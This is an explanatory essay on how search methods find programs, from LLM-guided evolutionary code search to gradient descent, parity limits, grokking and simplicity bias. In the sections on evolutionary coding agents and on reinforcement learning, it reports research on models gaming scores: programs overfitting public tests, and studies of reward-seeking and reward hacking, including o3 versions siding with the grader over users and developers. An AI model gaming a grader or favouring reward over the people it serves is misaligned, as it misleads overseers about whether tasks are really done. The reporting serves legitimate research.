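A language model trained on a large amount of code can serve as a proposal network for almost any programming task. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in *Nature* in January 2024, combined such a model with evolutionary search. The company's AlphaEvolve followed in 2025. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, uses a language model to modify some of the better ones, and scores the results with an evaluator that the user usually supplies. Such systems may keep the population varied by evolving separate groups, called islands, or by keeping the best program of each of several types.

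The language model can make changes that random mutation would almost never find. In Silva's system, five coupled choices of operation have 418 million combinations. If a model has learned that a five-step routine often solves this kind of problem, it might write the whole routine once in a hundred attempts. Silva's lower bound doesn't apply to such a search, because the model also uses the problem description and the existing code. The search is again limited by what the model can propose, as in Barber and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4 on grid puzzles.

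*CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system of this kind that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. It also beat two other open-source systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine problems when all three had the same budget. These results depended partly on what the language models had learned from existing code and text before the search began, and partly on the knowledge of the people who specified the problems and the scoring.

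People can contribute a lot to the search. AlphaEvolve's users describe the problem in words and usually supply a simple first program as well as the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that subject experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that best guided the system towards valid solutions. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) also starts from expert-guided instructions for the task. The language model needs no extra training on the problem, which *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) describes as a feature of AlphaEvolve's approach. That paper uses the approach to look for grids of 0s and 1s that have as many 1s as possible while avoiding certain patterns.

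A high final score doesn't show what the search contributed. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs of four open-source systems with five language models. The tasks were six mathematics problems and ten competitive programming problems, and each run lasted 100 rounds.

The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, but two other kinds were more likely to raise the score. Changes to the program's overall design had 1.55 times the usual odds of raising it, and changes that brought in outside software had 3.58 times. The second figure is less reliable because it comes from only 104 edits, and the language model that classified the edits matched human labels poorly on this category.

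Much of the later progress in the runs on mathematics problems could have come from tuning numbers. The researchers took programs from the middle of runs and optimised their numerical settings, using only 24 evaluations each, without changing their structure. In 13 of 15 cases, the result equalled or beat the best program from the entire run. On one geometry problem, the evolutionary run reached a score of 0.521 and tuning reached 0.886. The runs also wasted effort, since in the median run about 30 per cent of the lines the model added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier.

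Pelleriti and colleagues also returned to 36 points where a run had found a new best program and gave a language model the same prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically achieved about 76 per cent of the original score. Most of the gain at these points therefore came from what the model could do with that prompt rather than from one lucky edit.

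Search by score can also find programs that raise the score without doing the task better. In the programming tasks, the systems optimised a public score, and the researchers then checked the programs on private tests. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30 per cent of the problems they were checked on. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve raised its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests, while OpenEvolve gained 1,606.

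Giving the language model more information than a score can reduce the number of candidates that have to be evaluated. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) lets the model design and run its own experiments on a program between evaluations. On two tasks of designing problem-solving heuristics, with three different language models, this system produced better programs than an otherwise identical one that could not experiment. Its programs were also better on problem instances not used in the search. It reached the other system's final quality with far fewer evaluations, but the total computation was similar because experiments also use computation. On 12 problems of recovering an equation from data, it found the correct form more often.

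### How people might search for hypotheses

People face the same problem when they look for a rule or a theory. *Theory learning as stochastic search in the language of thought* (Ullman, Goodman and Tenenbaum, 2012) models children's learning as MCMC over sets of logical laws. In one example, a child plays with metal objects that look identical and finds that some pairs attract or repel each other. One possible law is that two objects interact if both are magnetic and at least one is a magnet. The child can't see which objects are magnets, and the word "magnet" has no meaning until the child has a law that uses it. In Silva's terms, the concept and the law are coupled, because neither explains anything without the other.

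The model handles this with two nested searches. The outer search makes random changes to the laws, and may introduce a new concept as a blank label. For each set of laws, the inner search looks for the assignment of labels to objects that best explains the observations. The outer search then accepts or rejects the change based on how simple the laws are and how well they fit. The model therefore doesn't have to propose a law and sort the objects in one step. To make the search more efficient, it also draws many of its proposals from templates for laws that are useful in many subjects, and uses annealing to reduce random exploration over time.

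In simulations, the model learned a simplified theory of magnetism and a classification of objects and their properties. It had setbacks and sudden improvements, but it usually reached a good theory eventually. Ullman and colleagues think its learning qualitatively resembles children's development. They present the model as proof that such a search can work, which does not show that children search this way.

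In *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (2024), Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues compared models with people. They gave 389 people examples of 100 rules that turn one list of numbers into another. One rule repeats every number, so that 9, 2 becomes 9, 9, 2, 2, and nearly everyone learned it within three examples. Another, which about half the participants never learned, returns the third, second and first numbers, then a 4, then the fifth and seventh numbers.

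Rule and colleagues argue that small random changes are too inefficient to explain how quickly people learn such rules. Their model searches over metaprograms, which are programs that build and revise other programs. A metaprogram can begin by storing all the examples, like the program that stored 01010101, and then apply operations that look for structure in them. Suppose it has stored that 1, 3 becomes 1, 1, 3, 3 and that 9, 2 becomes 9, 9, 2, 2. An operation called AntiUnify replaces the parts that differ with variables, which gives the rule that x, y becomes x, x, y, y. Another operation can introduce recursion, so that the rule works for lists of any length. A single step of this search can therefore change many parts of a program at once, in ways that depend on the data.

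This model matched human performance more accurately than the alternatives and needed orders of magnitude less search. The computation it needed to equal the median person was consistent with conservative estimates of human thinking time. Most of the 100 rules emphasised kinds of reasoning that its operations could exploit, which gave it an advantage in the comparison. Rule and colleagues also chose those operations to suit lists and programs, and they don't claim that people use the same ones.

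## Gradient descent as a search method: what it can and cannot find

Gradient descent gets more information from each evaluation than a search that only scores models. A score is one number for the whole model, whereas a gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change with each weight. Computing all these rates takes only a few times as long as computing the loss. They are very useful when small changes to the weights improve the fit, but almost useless when only the full solution improves it, even if that solution is a short program.

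### The price of a gradient

Take a network with two weights, a and b, that multiplies its input x by a and then multiplies the result by b. With x = 2, a = 3 and b = 0.5, the intermediate value is 6 and the output is 3. If the target is 5 and the loss is half the squared error, the loss is 2. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute a gradient, works backwards from the output:

1. The output is 2 too low, so raising it lowers the loss at a rate of 2.
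2. Raising b raises the output at a rate of 6, and so lowers the loss at a rate of 2 × 6 = 12.
3. Raising the intermediate value raises the output at a rate of 0.5, and raising a raises the intermediate value at a rate of 2. Raising a therefore lowers the loss at a rate of 2 × 0.5 × 2 = 2.

If we change each weight by 0.01 times its rate, b becomes 0.62 and a becomes 3.02. The output rises to about 3.74, and the loss falls to about 0.79.

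We used the rate from step 1 to calculate the rates for both weights. In a deep network, the calculation for each layer reuses the rates of the layer after it, so the backward pass takes only about twice as much computation as the output, however many weights there are. To estimate the same rates from scores, we would have to nudge each weight in turn and evaluate the network again. A network with a million weights would need a million extra evaluations, instead of the equivalent of about two.

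A search by score could try random directions instead of following the gradient, but in a million dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient, with a cosine of about 0.001 in magnitude. A small step in that direction changes the loss about a thousandth as much as an equally long step along the gradient, and half the time it increases the loss.

### Smoothness, partial credit, spare weights and noise

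A gradient is a slope at a point, so gradient descent needs a continuous space of models. A network can output half the sum of two numbers plus half their product, and gradient descent can then shift the balance gradually. Programs are discrete, so none lies halfway between one that adds two numbers and one that multiplies them.

For gradient descent to work, partial solutions also have to lower the loss. Suppose a network's output is the product of three weights that all start at 0.1, and the target is 1. The slope for each weight is about 0.01, because it depends on the product of the other two. With ten weights, the slope is about 10⁻⁹. In Silva's lower bound for search by score, changing only some of the coupled choices has no effect. A continuous model gives some signal for a partial change, but in this example the signal shrinks tenfold with each extra weight in the product.

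Extra weights make the search less likely to get stuck. In 2018, Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir studied ReLU networks trained on data from another network of the same size. They proved that for sizes from 6 to 20 units, the loss has local minima, points where no small step lowers the loss even though better weights exist elsewhere. In their experiments, training often ended at one of these points, but adding a few units made this much rarer.

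Randomness helps in two ways. Training starts from random weights because two units that start with identical weights get identical gradients and stay identical. Most training also uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples. This takes less computation than using all the data, and errors in the estimate can move the weights off a flat stretch where the exact gradient is close to zero. These errors can also hide a weak signal, since the average over B examples has a random error of about 1/√B.

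### Parity

A parity function is defined by a hidden subset S of its n input bits. The label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in S are 1, and 0 otherwise. A program that computes it needs only a short loop and n bits to mark which positions belong to S, so for n = 100, Solomonoff induction's total log loss on the labels is little more than 100 bits.

Linear algebra finds the subset quickly if the labels contain no errors. Let s₁ be 1 if the first position is in S and 0 if it isn't, and so on. Each example is then a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose that 110 has the label 1, 011 has the label 1, and 111 has the label 0:

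- s₁ + s₂ = 1
- s₂ + s₃ = 1
- s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives s₃ = 1. The second then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1, so S contains the first and third positions. For 100 bits, 110 random examples determine S with at least 99.9 per cent probability, and solving the equations takes about a million steps.

A search by score has no such help, because every wrong subset gives the right label on exactly half of all inputs, even if it differs from S in only one position. The gradient is hardly better. The reason is easiest to see with the bits and labels written as +1 and −1, which makes the parity function χ_S(x) the product of the bits in S.

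1. If S and T are different subsets, χ_S · χ_T is the parity of the positions that belong to exactly one of them. It is +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, so it averages zero. In other words, any two different parity functions are uncorrelated.
2. Let f(x) be the network's output and let the loss be the average of ½(f(x) − χ_S(x))². For one weight, let g(x) be the rate at which the output changes with that weight. The slope of the loss is the average of f · g minus the average of χ_S · g, and only the second average depends on S.
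3. Because the parity functions are uncorrelated, a version of Pythagoras's theorem applies. If we square the average of χ_S · g and add up the results for all 2ⁿ subsets, the total is the average of g². Suppose this is 1. The typical square is then 2⁻ⁿ, so the typical signal about S has a size of only 2^(−n/2).

For n = 100, the signal is about 10⁻¹⁵. The 32-bit numbers common in training keep only about seven significant digits, so rounding would usually erase it. Even with exact arithmetic, we would need about 10³⁰ examples to reduce the random error to the same size. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah proved a bound of this form in 2017. In their experiments, training made no visible progress on parities of about 30 bits.

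### Statistical queries

The same argument covers any method that learns only from averages. In the statistical query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in 1993, a learner chooses a function of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average to within some tolerance τ. It never sees individual examples. Gradient descent with large batches works much like this, with a tolerance set by rounding and sampling error.

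For parities, each average consists of a part that doesn't depend on S and a correlation between χ_S and some function chosen by the learner. By the Pythagorean argument, this correlation can exceed τ for at most 1/τ² subsets. If the learner receives only the first part as its answer, it can therefore rule out at most 1/τ² subsets. It needs about

τ² · 2ⁿ

queries to find S in the worst case.

With n = 100 and a tolerance of one in a million, that is about 10¹⁸ queries. Training a million weights for a million steps uses only 10¹² slopes. For all but about one subset S in a million, none of those slopes would detectably depend on S. The bound still applies to larger networks, since each extra weight adds only one query per step.

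Linear algebra avoids the bound because it uses each example exactly, but a few wrong labels make it fail. For parities with random label errors, Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman published an algorithm in 2003 that takes time 2^(O(n / log n)), which is slightly faster than trying every subset.

### Sparse parities and staircases

If S contains only k bits, there are about n^k / k! possible subsets. When k is small, this number is feasible and gradient descent can succeed. In 2022, Boaz Barak and colleagues trained several kinds of network on such sparse parities, including two-layer networks and Transformers. The loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. The number of steps before the drop grew roughly like n to a power proportional to k, which is close to the limit for statistical queries.

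Training moved the networks toward the answer from the start, rather than searching at random. Take a ReLU unit with 101 inputs and equal starting weights, and let S be the set of four relevant inputs. The part of the initial gradient that depends on S is about 0.0004 for each of the four relevant weights and 0.000012 for each of the other 97. So the relevant weights grow about 32 times as fast at first, although the loss hardly changes. Barak and colleagues proved that training can amplify such a gap enough to find S.

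Gradient descent still needs far more examples than brute force to find the four bits. There are about four million subsets of that size, and trying them all usually identifies the right one from about 30 examples. Measuring a slope of 0.0004 reliably takes tens of millions of random examples. In 2024, Yiwen Kou and colleagues proved that a variant of SGD that uses only the sign of each slope can learn sparse parities with about n^(k−1) examples.

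Other functions of the same bits are much easier because they have useful partial solutions. Consider

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

The first term is correlated with a single bit, so the weights on x₁ grow quickly. Some units then respond to x₁, and the product x₁x₂ gives those units a strong signal about x₂. Once the network has learned that product, it can find x₃ in the same way. Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues call this a staircase. In 2022, Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz studied when wide two-layer networks can learn a function of a few bits from a number of examples proportional to n. They proved that it is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for each successive term to add at most one new bit.

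The three researchers then defined a function's leap as the largest number of new bits that a learner has to find at once, if it takes the terms in the best order. They conjectured that SGD needs about n² steps for a leap of 1 or 2, and n^leap steps for larger leaps, ignoring logarithmic factors. They proved a version of this for some functions of Gaussian inputs, under extra assumptions about how training runs. For 100 input bits, the conjecture gives:

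| Function | Leap | Approximate steps |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 10⁴ |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 2 | 10⁴ |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 10⁶ |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ | 5 | 10¹⁰ |

The leap limits gradient descent much as coupling width limits search by score. The first function in the table needs a slightly longer program than the third, but gradient descent should learn it in about a hundredth as many steps.

Changing the data can help as much as changing the function. Suppose each input bit is +1 three-quarters of the time instead of half the time, and the label is the parity of four of the bits. Each of those four bits then has a covariance of about 0.09 with the label, however many irrelevant bits there are, and the irrelevant bits have zero covariance with it. Abbe, Elisabetta Cornacchia and Aryo Lotfi proved in 2023 that when the training data mix balanced and unbalanced inputs, training on the unbalanced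 ones first can reduce the number of steps needed to learn parities.

Including intermediate answers in the training data also helps. If the data include the running parity after each relevant bit, the learner has to find only one new bit at a time. Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua proved in 2022 that such data make some otherwise unlearnable parity problems learnable in polynomial time.

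### Networks built to run other learners

In 2020, Abbe and Colin Sandon proved that SGD on a polynomial-size network can learn any class of functions that some polynomial-time algorithm can learn from examples, if we can choose the network and its starting weights. These classes include parities, so the theorem seems to contradict the parity results.

The construction turns the network into a computer. It reserves some weights as memory, and the gradient from a single example changes those weights so that they record the example. The rest of the network carries out the next step of whatever learning algorithm we built into the starting weights. For parities, we could build in an algorithm that solves linear equations.

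The theorem requires small batches or very precise arithmetic, because a single example gives one equation about the hidden subset, and averaging over many examples destroys this information. In 2021, Abbe, Sandon and three colleagues showed that the power of SGD depends on how precise its gradients are for a given batch size. SGD can imitate any efficient learner that works from examples if the precision is high enough, but can do no more than a statistical query learner if it is too low.

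Ordinary training instead starts from a standard network with random weights, and nothing suggests that these weights happen to contain a program for solving linear equations. In Abbe and Sandon's network, the inductive bias comes from the algorithm that the designer installed, and gradient descent merely runs it. The theorem also covers only what efficient learners can do, so gradient descent still can't learn pseudorandom labels.

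### Learning modular addition

Trained networks sometimes contain a recognisable algorithm that nobody programmed. The best-known example is a small Transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed in 2023. They had trained it to add numbers modulo the prime 113, using about 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. Much later in training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to almost 100 per cent. Alethea Power and colleagues had discovered this kind of delayed generalisation in 2022 and named it grokking.

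The network that generalised was using trigonometry. It represented each number a as a point on a circle, at an angle of 2πka/113 for some whole number k, called a frequency. It then combined the sines and cosines of the two inputs to get the angle for a + b. For each possible answer c, it calculated a score close to

the sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over a few frequencies k.

Every cosine is 1 when c is the right answer. With a single frequency of 1, an answer off by one would score 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. With the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, the right answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2.

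The sudden rise in accuracy hid a gradual process, as the sudden drop in loss did for sparse parities. Nanda and colleagues found that the trigonometric mechanism grew while accuracy on unseen pairs was still low. Accuracy jumped when training removed most of what the network had memorised. Training included weight decay, a small penalty on large weights. Once memorisation and the trigonometric mechanism both fitted the training data, the penalty kept favouring the trigonometric mechanism because it needed smaller weights.

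In modular addition, unlike in a large parity function, a partial solution lowers the loss. The answer depends on only two numbers, and learning even one frequency helps because it makes answers on the far side of the circle from the correct one less likely. Further frequencies sharpen the prediction.

### Programs built step by step

*Deep learning as program synthesis* (Furman, 2026) proposes that modular addition is typical of deep learning. On this hypothesis, deep learning succeeds because it searches for simple programs that explain the data, and it assembles them from parts instead of enumerating candidates. Furman uses "program" to mean a solution built from small pieces, each using only a few inputs. The post also draws on work by Chris Olah and colleagues, who traced connections in the image classifier InceptionV1. They found that units for wheels, windows and car bodies feed into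 a unit for cars, and that the same edge detectors help detect many different objects.

Furman accepts that these examples show only that networks can learn such solutions, and that explaining how training finds them is a separate problem. The known approximations to Solomonoff induction take exponential time, while gradient descent uses only local slopes. It must somehow favour simple programs although the loss doesn't mention program length. (A preference for simple functions could also come from the space of weights itself, in which case random sampling might find them too.)

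The proposed answer concerns the parameter-function map, which takes a network's weights to the function the network computes. Suppose we could change the function directly, moving in a straight line from the current one to a perfect one. At a fraction t of the way, every error would be multiplied by 1 − t and the squared loss by (1 − t)², so the loss would fall all the way. Whether training succeeds then depends on whether small changes to the weights can move the function in roughly that direction. Furman conjectures that programs with shared parts are close together in this sense, and that simpler programs lie on the way to more complex ones.

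The loss also falls along the straight path through function space to a parity function, reaching a quarter of its starting value halfway. But for a typical parity of 100 bits, changing any single weight barely moves the function in that direction. Furman is therefore right to look for the answer in the parameter-function map. But parity functions have short programs, so having a short program isn't enough to put a function within reach of gradient descent. The staircase results support the narrower hypothesis that training finds programs whose parts lower the loss as they are added.

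Another objection is that researchers have fully decoded very few networks, mostly ones trained on simple tasks. Furman compares the rest to a microprocessor. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulated chip running Atari games. The chip was certainly running programs, but they could not recover how it worked. The comparison shows that a network may contain a program we can't read, but it isn't evidence that any particular network does. It also makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

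There is also no agreed way to decide which program a network contains. A stored table and the trigonometric method give the same answers to all 12,769 sums, so knowing the function a network computes doesn't identify its program. Nor can we easily divide the space of possible weights into regions, one for each program, because the network's behaviour changes smoothly between regions. Furman regards this as an unsolved problem. Even for a task as simple as modular addition, the data don't determine which program training finds. In 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some networks trained on this task use a different algorithm from the one Nanda's team had decoded, and that changes to the architecture affect which one appears.

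Some evidence for step-by-step construction comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports that an agent trained in a small grid world went through distinct stages. At each transition, the agent's shortfall in reward dropped sharply and a geometric measure of its complexity rose. The paper's theorem predicts this order, from simple policies to complex ones, but it concerns a Bayesian average over policies, so the evidence about gradient descent comes from the experiment.

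### Reinforcement learning as selection

In reinforcement learning, a language model might write an answer, for example, and a grader would score it. Training usually can't backpropagate through the grader, so it raises the probability of answers that scored above average and lowers the probability of the others. Backpropagation still computes how to change every weight to make an answer more likely, but the model learns nothing about a good answer that it never tries.

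Suppose a model shows some behaviour with probability p, and that a single adjustable number, the log-odds of the behaviour, controls p. If the behaviour earns a reward of r₁ and the alternative earns r₀, the slope of the average reward is

p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀).

For the same advantage in reward, the slope is about 25 times as large for a behaviour that the model shows half the time as for one it shows 1 per cent of the time. If training follows this slope exactly, a behaviour that starts at 1 per cent takes about eight times as long to reach 50 per cent as one that starts at 10 per cent. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls such effects "rich-get-richer dynamics".

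*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* applies a similar idea to patterns of reasoning. A pattern spreads to the extent that it leads to behaviour that causes training to select it, and its final frequency also depends on an implicit prior. The post compares this to Bayesian updating. In one common set-up the comparison is exact, as Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley explained in 2022. If training penalises the model for moving away from its starting probabilities, the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to

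(starting probability) × e^(reward / β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an answer starts with a probability of one in a million and earns 1 more than all the others. With β = 0.1, its probability rises only to about 2 per cent. With β = 0.05, it rises to 99.8 per cent. This describes the optimum, and a real training run may never sample such a rare answer.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a general framework for measuring how these training pressures make a model's traits more or less common. The researchers tested it on several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

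*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, which is earning high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. A reward-seeking model reasons about what will earn reward and acts accordingly. It may notice that it could write code that cheats a test, but do the task properly because it expects the grader to catch the cheating. Conversely, a simple game-playing program can exploit a flaw in its scoring without any concept of reward.

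Training in varied environments could favor general strategies over local tricks. Suppose training allows 10,000 attempts. If all of them take place in one environment, a trick that works only there can improve on every attempt. If they are split evenly among 100 environments, each such trick can improve on at most 100 attempts, while a strategy that works everywhere can still improve on all 10,000.

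*Physics of RL*, an earlier post, works this out in a toy model. Each attempt at a task uses either reward-seeking reasoning or a local skill. The learner improves at each separately, and improvement in one environment partly carries over to similar ones. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts out more effective and the local skill doesn't catch up too quickly. It can also win if the two start out equally effective but reward-seeking improves faster. As the number of environments grows, reward-seeking can win from a lower starting probability if it is more effective on average and carries over at least as well as the local skills. In the examples, the number of environments needed is roughly a power of 1/p, where p is that starting probability.

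The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including that getting better at a task in the ordinary way never helps reward-seeking attempts. A commenter objected that the post should account for how hard a skill is to learn. If one general strategy can replace many local skills, training should favour it because it is easier to learn. But if reward-seeking works only by drawing on those local skills, it is one more thing to learn, and the model would do better to keep improving the skills. The commenter also pointed out that arithmetic is useful in many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training may therefore favour the general abilities that developers want as well as the strategies they don't.

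Direct tests of reward-seeking have given mixed results. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on versions of o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more often with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. On the selection account, both results could be right, because Olmo 3 may have started with too little reward-seeking for training to amplify, or its training tasks may have given reward-seeking no advantage.

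## Whether simple functions fill most of weight space

A network may be biased towards simple functions before training. If most of the weight settings that fit the data compute simple functions, almost any search that finds a fit will probably end at a simple one, and gradient descent matters mainly because it is fast. In small networks, random weights favour simple functions by many orders of magnitude. Researchers still disagree about whether this bias explains why trained networks generalise, or whether gradient descent adds something essential.

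### Random weights and random functions

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) examines which functions a network computes when its weights are chosen at random. The parameter-function map takes each setting of the weights to the function it produces. Many settings give the same function, so some functions can take up far more of weight space than others.

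A single unit with two inputs shows this. Suppose it outputs 1 if b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive and 0 otherwise, where each input is 0 or 1. Two of the 16 possible functions of two bits are constant (always 0 or always 1), so if we chose the four outputs by tossing coins, we would get a constant function 12.5 per cent of the time. If we instead draw b, w₁ and w₂ independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, we get a constant function about 55 per cent of the time, because b is part of all four sums and pushes all four outputs in the same direction. We never get the function that is 1 when exactly one input is 1, because no choice of the three numbers computes it. Larger networks can compute almost every function of their inputs, but random weights still produce some functions more often than others.

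### The coding-theorem argument

Levin's coding theorem states that a universal computer running on random bits prints x with probability 2^(−K(x)), up to a constant factor. A neural network is not a universal computer, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) derives a weaker version for any map from a finite set of inputs to a set of outputs. For a network, the inputs are weight settings (rounded to finitely many digits) and the outputs are functions.

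1. Given the map, a short program can run it on every input and list the probability P(x) of each output x. The program may take extremely long, but description length ignores running time.
2. A standard code then gives each output a codeword of about log(1/P(x)) + 1 bits.
3. The short program and the codeword together describe x. The complexity of x, given the map, is therefore at most log(1/P(x)) plus a constant.

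Rearranging gives P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x | map) + constant), so each extra bit of complexity halves the upper bound on an output's probability. If the map itself has a short description, K(x | map) is close to K(x). To test the bound, Dingle and colleagues replaced K(x) with an estimate from a file-compression method and let two constants vary from map to map. The bound held well for several very different systems. In one, the inputs were RNA sequences of 55 letters and the outputs were the shapes they fold into. Half of all sequences folded into fewer than 0.1 per cent of the shapes.

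The argument gives only an upper bound on each output's probability, so it does not prove that simple outputs are more likely. A map that copies its n-bit input gives every output a probability of 2^(−n). This satisfies the bound, since no n-bit string needs a description much longer than n bits, yet simple outputs are no more likely than others. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the bound describes the form a bias will take if there is one. Experiments are needed to find out whether a network has such a bias.

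Some simple outputs are also rare. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* reports that this is usual for maps less powerful than a universal computer, including a single unit with seven inputs. In larger networks, parity is probably a rare simple function, because flipping any relevant bit changes its output, whereas random networks tend to give similar inputs similar outputs.

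The map must also be simple. A map built from a random 32 × 32 matrix strongly favoured some outputs, but not the simple ones. The bound also applies to each output separately. If each 100-bit function is 2⁹⁰ times as rare as each 10-bit function, but there are 2⁹⁰ times as many of them, the two groups have the same total probability.

### Networks with seven inputs

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the bias in a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible settings, so a function is a list of 128 outputs, and there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They drew the weights at random up to 10 billion times and counted how often each function appeared. If all functions were equally likely, they would almost certainly not have seen any function twice.

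The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one came up about once in 89 draws. If the formula holds for all 2¹²⁸ functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. All the common functions had low Lempel–Ziv complexity, which roughly counts the new patterns that appear as we read through the 128 outputs. Changing the distribution of the random weights made very little difference.

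The researchers had no way to vary the bias in this experiment, so they could not show that it causes good generalisation. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied it in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, using a ten-layer network of tanh units, whose outputs level off at −1 and 1. When the random weights have a large enough spread, the bias towards simple functions weakens because the network enters a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer.

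With a spread of 1, the total probability of all functions of complexity K was nearly the same for every K. The number of functions grows as 2^K and the probability of each falls as about 2^(−K), so the two effects cancel. With a spread of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but this was too little to offset the greater number of complex functions. If the probability of each function fell as 2^(−0.8K), for example, the total would grow as 2^(0.2K), so every extra 100 bits of complexity would multiply it by about a million.

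The difference mattered after training too. Mingard and colleagues trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit each training set, and a learner that picks one of them uniformly at random does no better than chance on the test inputs. On simple targets, the network with a spread of 8 did much worse than the one with a spread of 1, and it usually learned functions more complex than the target. Both networks did badly on very complex targets.

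Changing the spread also changes where training starts, so the result might reflect a harder search as well as a weaker preference. A further test addresses this by predicting the outcome of training without gradient descent. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m, which is about 0.1 per cent when ε = 0.1 and m = 64. For each complexity, the researchers took the probability that a random network computes a function of that complexity and multiplied it by this factor, calculated from the most accurate such functions. The products predicted the main features of the complexities that training reached, for both networks, three targets and several amounts of data.

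On the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a larger spread again led to more complex random functions and worse test results. The networks were too large for Mingard and colleagues to repeat the full calculation. They also say that gradient descent may add useful biases of its own, and that these probably account for much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4.

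### Guess-and-check

The simplest way to separate a network's own bias from that of gradient descent is to train without gradients. Guess-and-check draws all the weights at random, tests them on the training data, and repeats until they fit. It therefore samples the weights that fit in proportion to their volume, meaning their probability under the distribution used for the draws.

If one draw fits with probability p, guess-and-check takes 1/p draws on average. Suppose the target function has a prior mass of 2^(−20), so that about one random draw in a million computes it. About a million draws are then enough on average, however many training examples there are, because the target fits all of them. The search may stop earlier at a wrong function that also fits, but standard bounds for finite classes imply that a large error is unlikely with a few hundred examples. A learner that chose functions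 uniformly would need about 2^m draws to fit m yes-or-no labels, even for the simplest target.

As in Levin search, the search time doubles with each extra bit. Nobody proposes guess-and-check as a practical method, but where it is feasible, it tests the volume hypothesis directly. The hypothesis is that, among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy most of the volume. If so, guess-and-check should generalise about as well as gradient descent.

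*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) describes conflicting experiments. In 2022, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues found that guess-and-check matched gradient descent and improved as the networks got wider. In 2024, Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein argued that how the random weights were chosen and how the loss was scaled had distorted that comparison. In Peleg and Hein's own experiments, guess-and-check generalised worse than gradient descent, and widening the networks helped only gradient descent. These experiments used at most 32 training examples with two possible labels, because the number of draws needed grows so quickly with more examples.

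Entao Yang and colleagues (2026) used a technique from molecular simulation to estimate how much of weight space gives each level of test performance. This let them use much more training data. In many of their tests, most of the low-loss volume contained networks that generalised at least as well as those trained with carefully tuned SGD, though in one case this advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

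### Width and depth in a solvable case

Alexander and colleagues prove that either side can be right, depending on the shape of the network. They study how to recover a grid of numbers, or matrix, from a few weighted sums of its entries. The true matrix has low rank, meaning that every row is a combination of the same few rows. In a matrix of rank one, every row is a multiple of a single row. If the first row is 1, 2, 3 and the second begins with 2, the rest of the second row must be 4, 6. The learner builds its matrix by multiplying several others, as a network without non-linear units would. The depth is the number of matrices multiplied, and the width is the size of the inner ones.

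As the width grows, guess-and-check becomes no better than drawing the weights once and ignoring the data. The entries of a very wide random product behave like independent random numbers, so fitting the measured sums gives no information about the rest of the matrix. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent from small starting weights does recover the matrix when the depth is two, there are no non-linear units and the measurements are suitable, so the volume hypothesis is false in this case.

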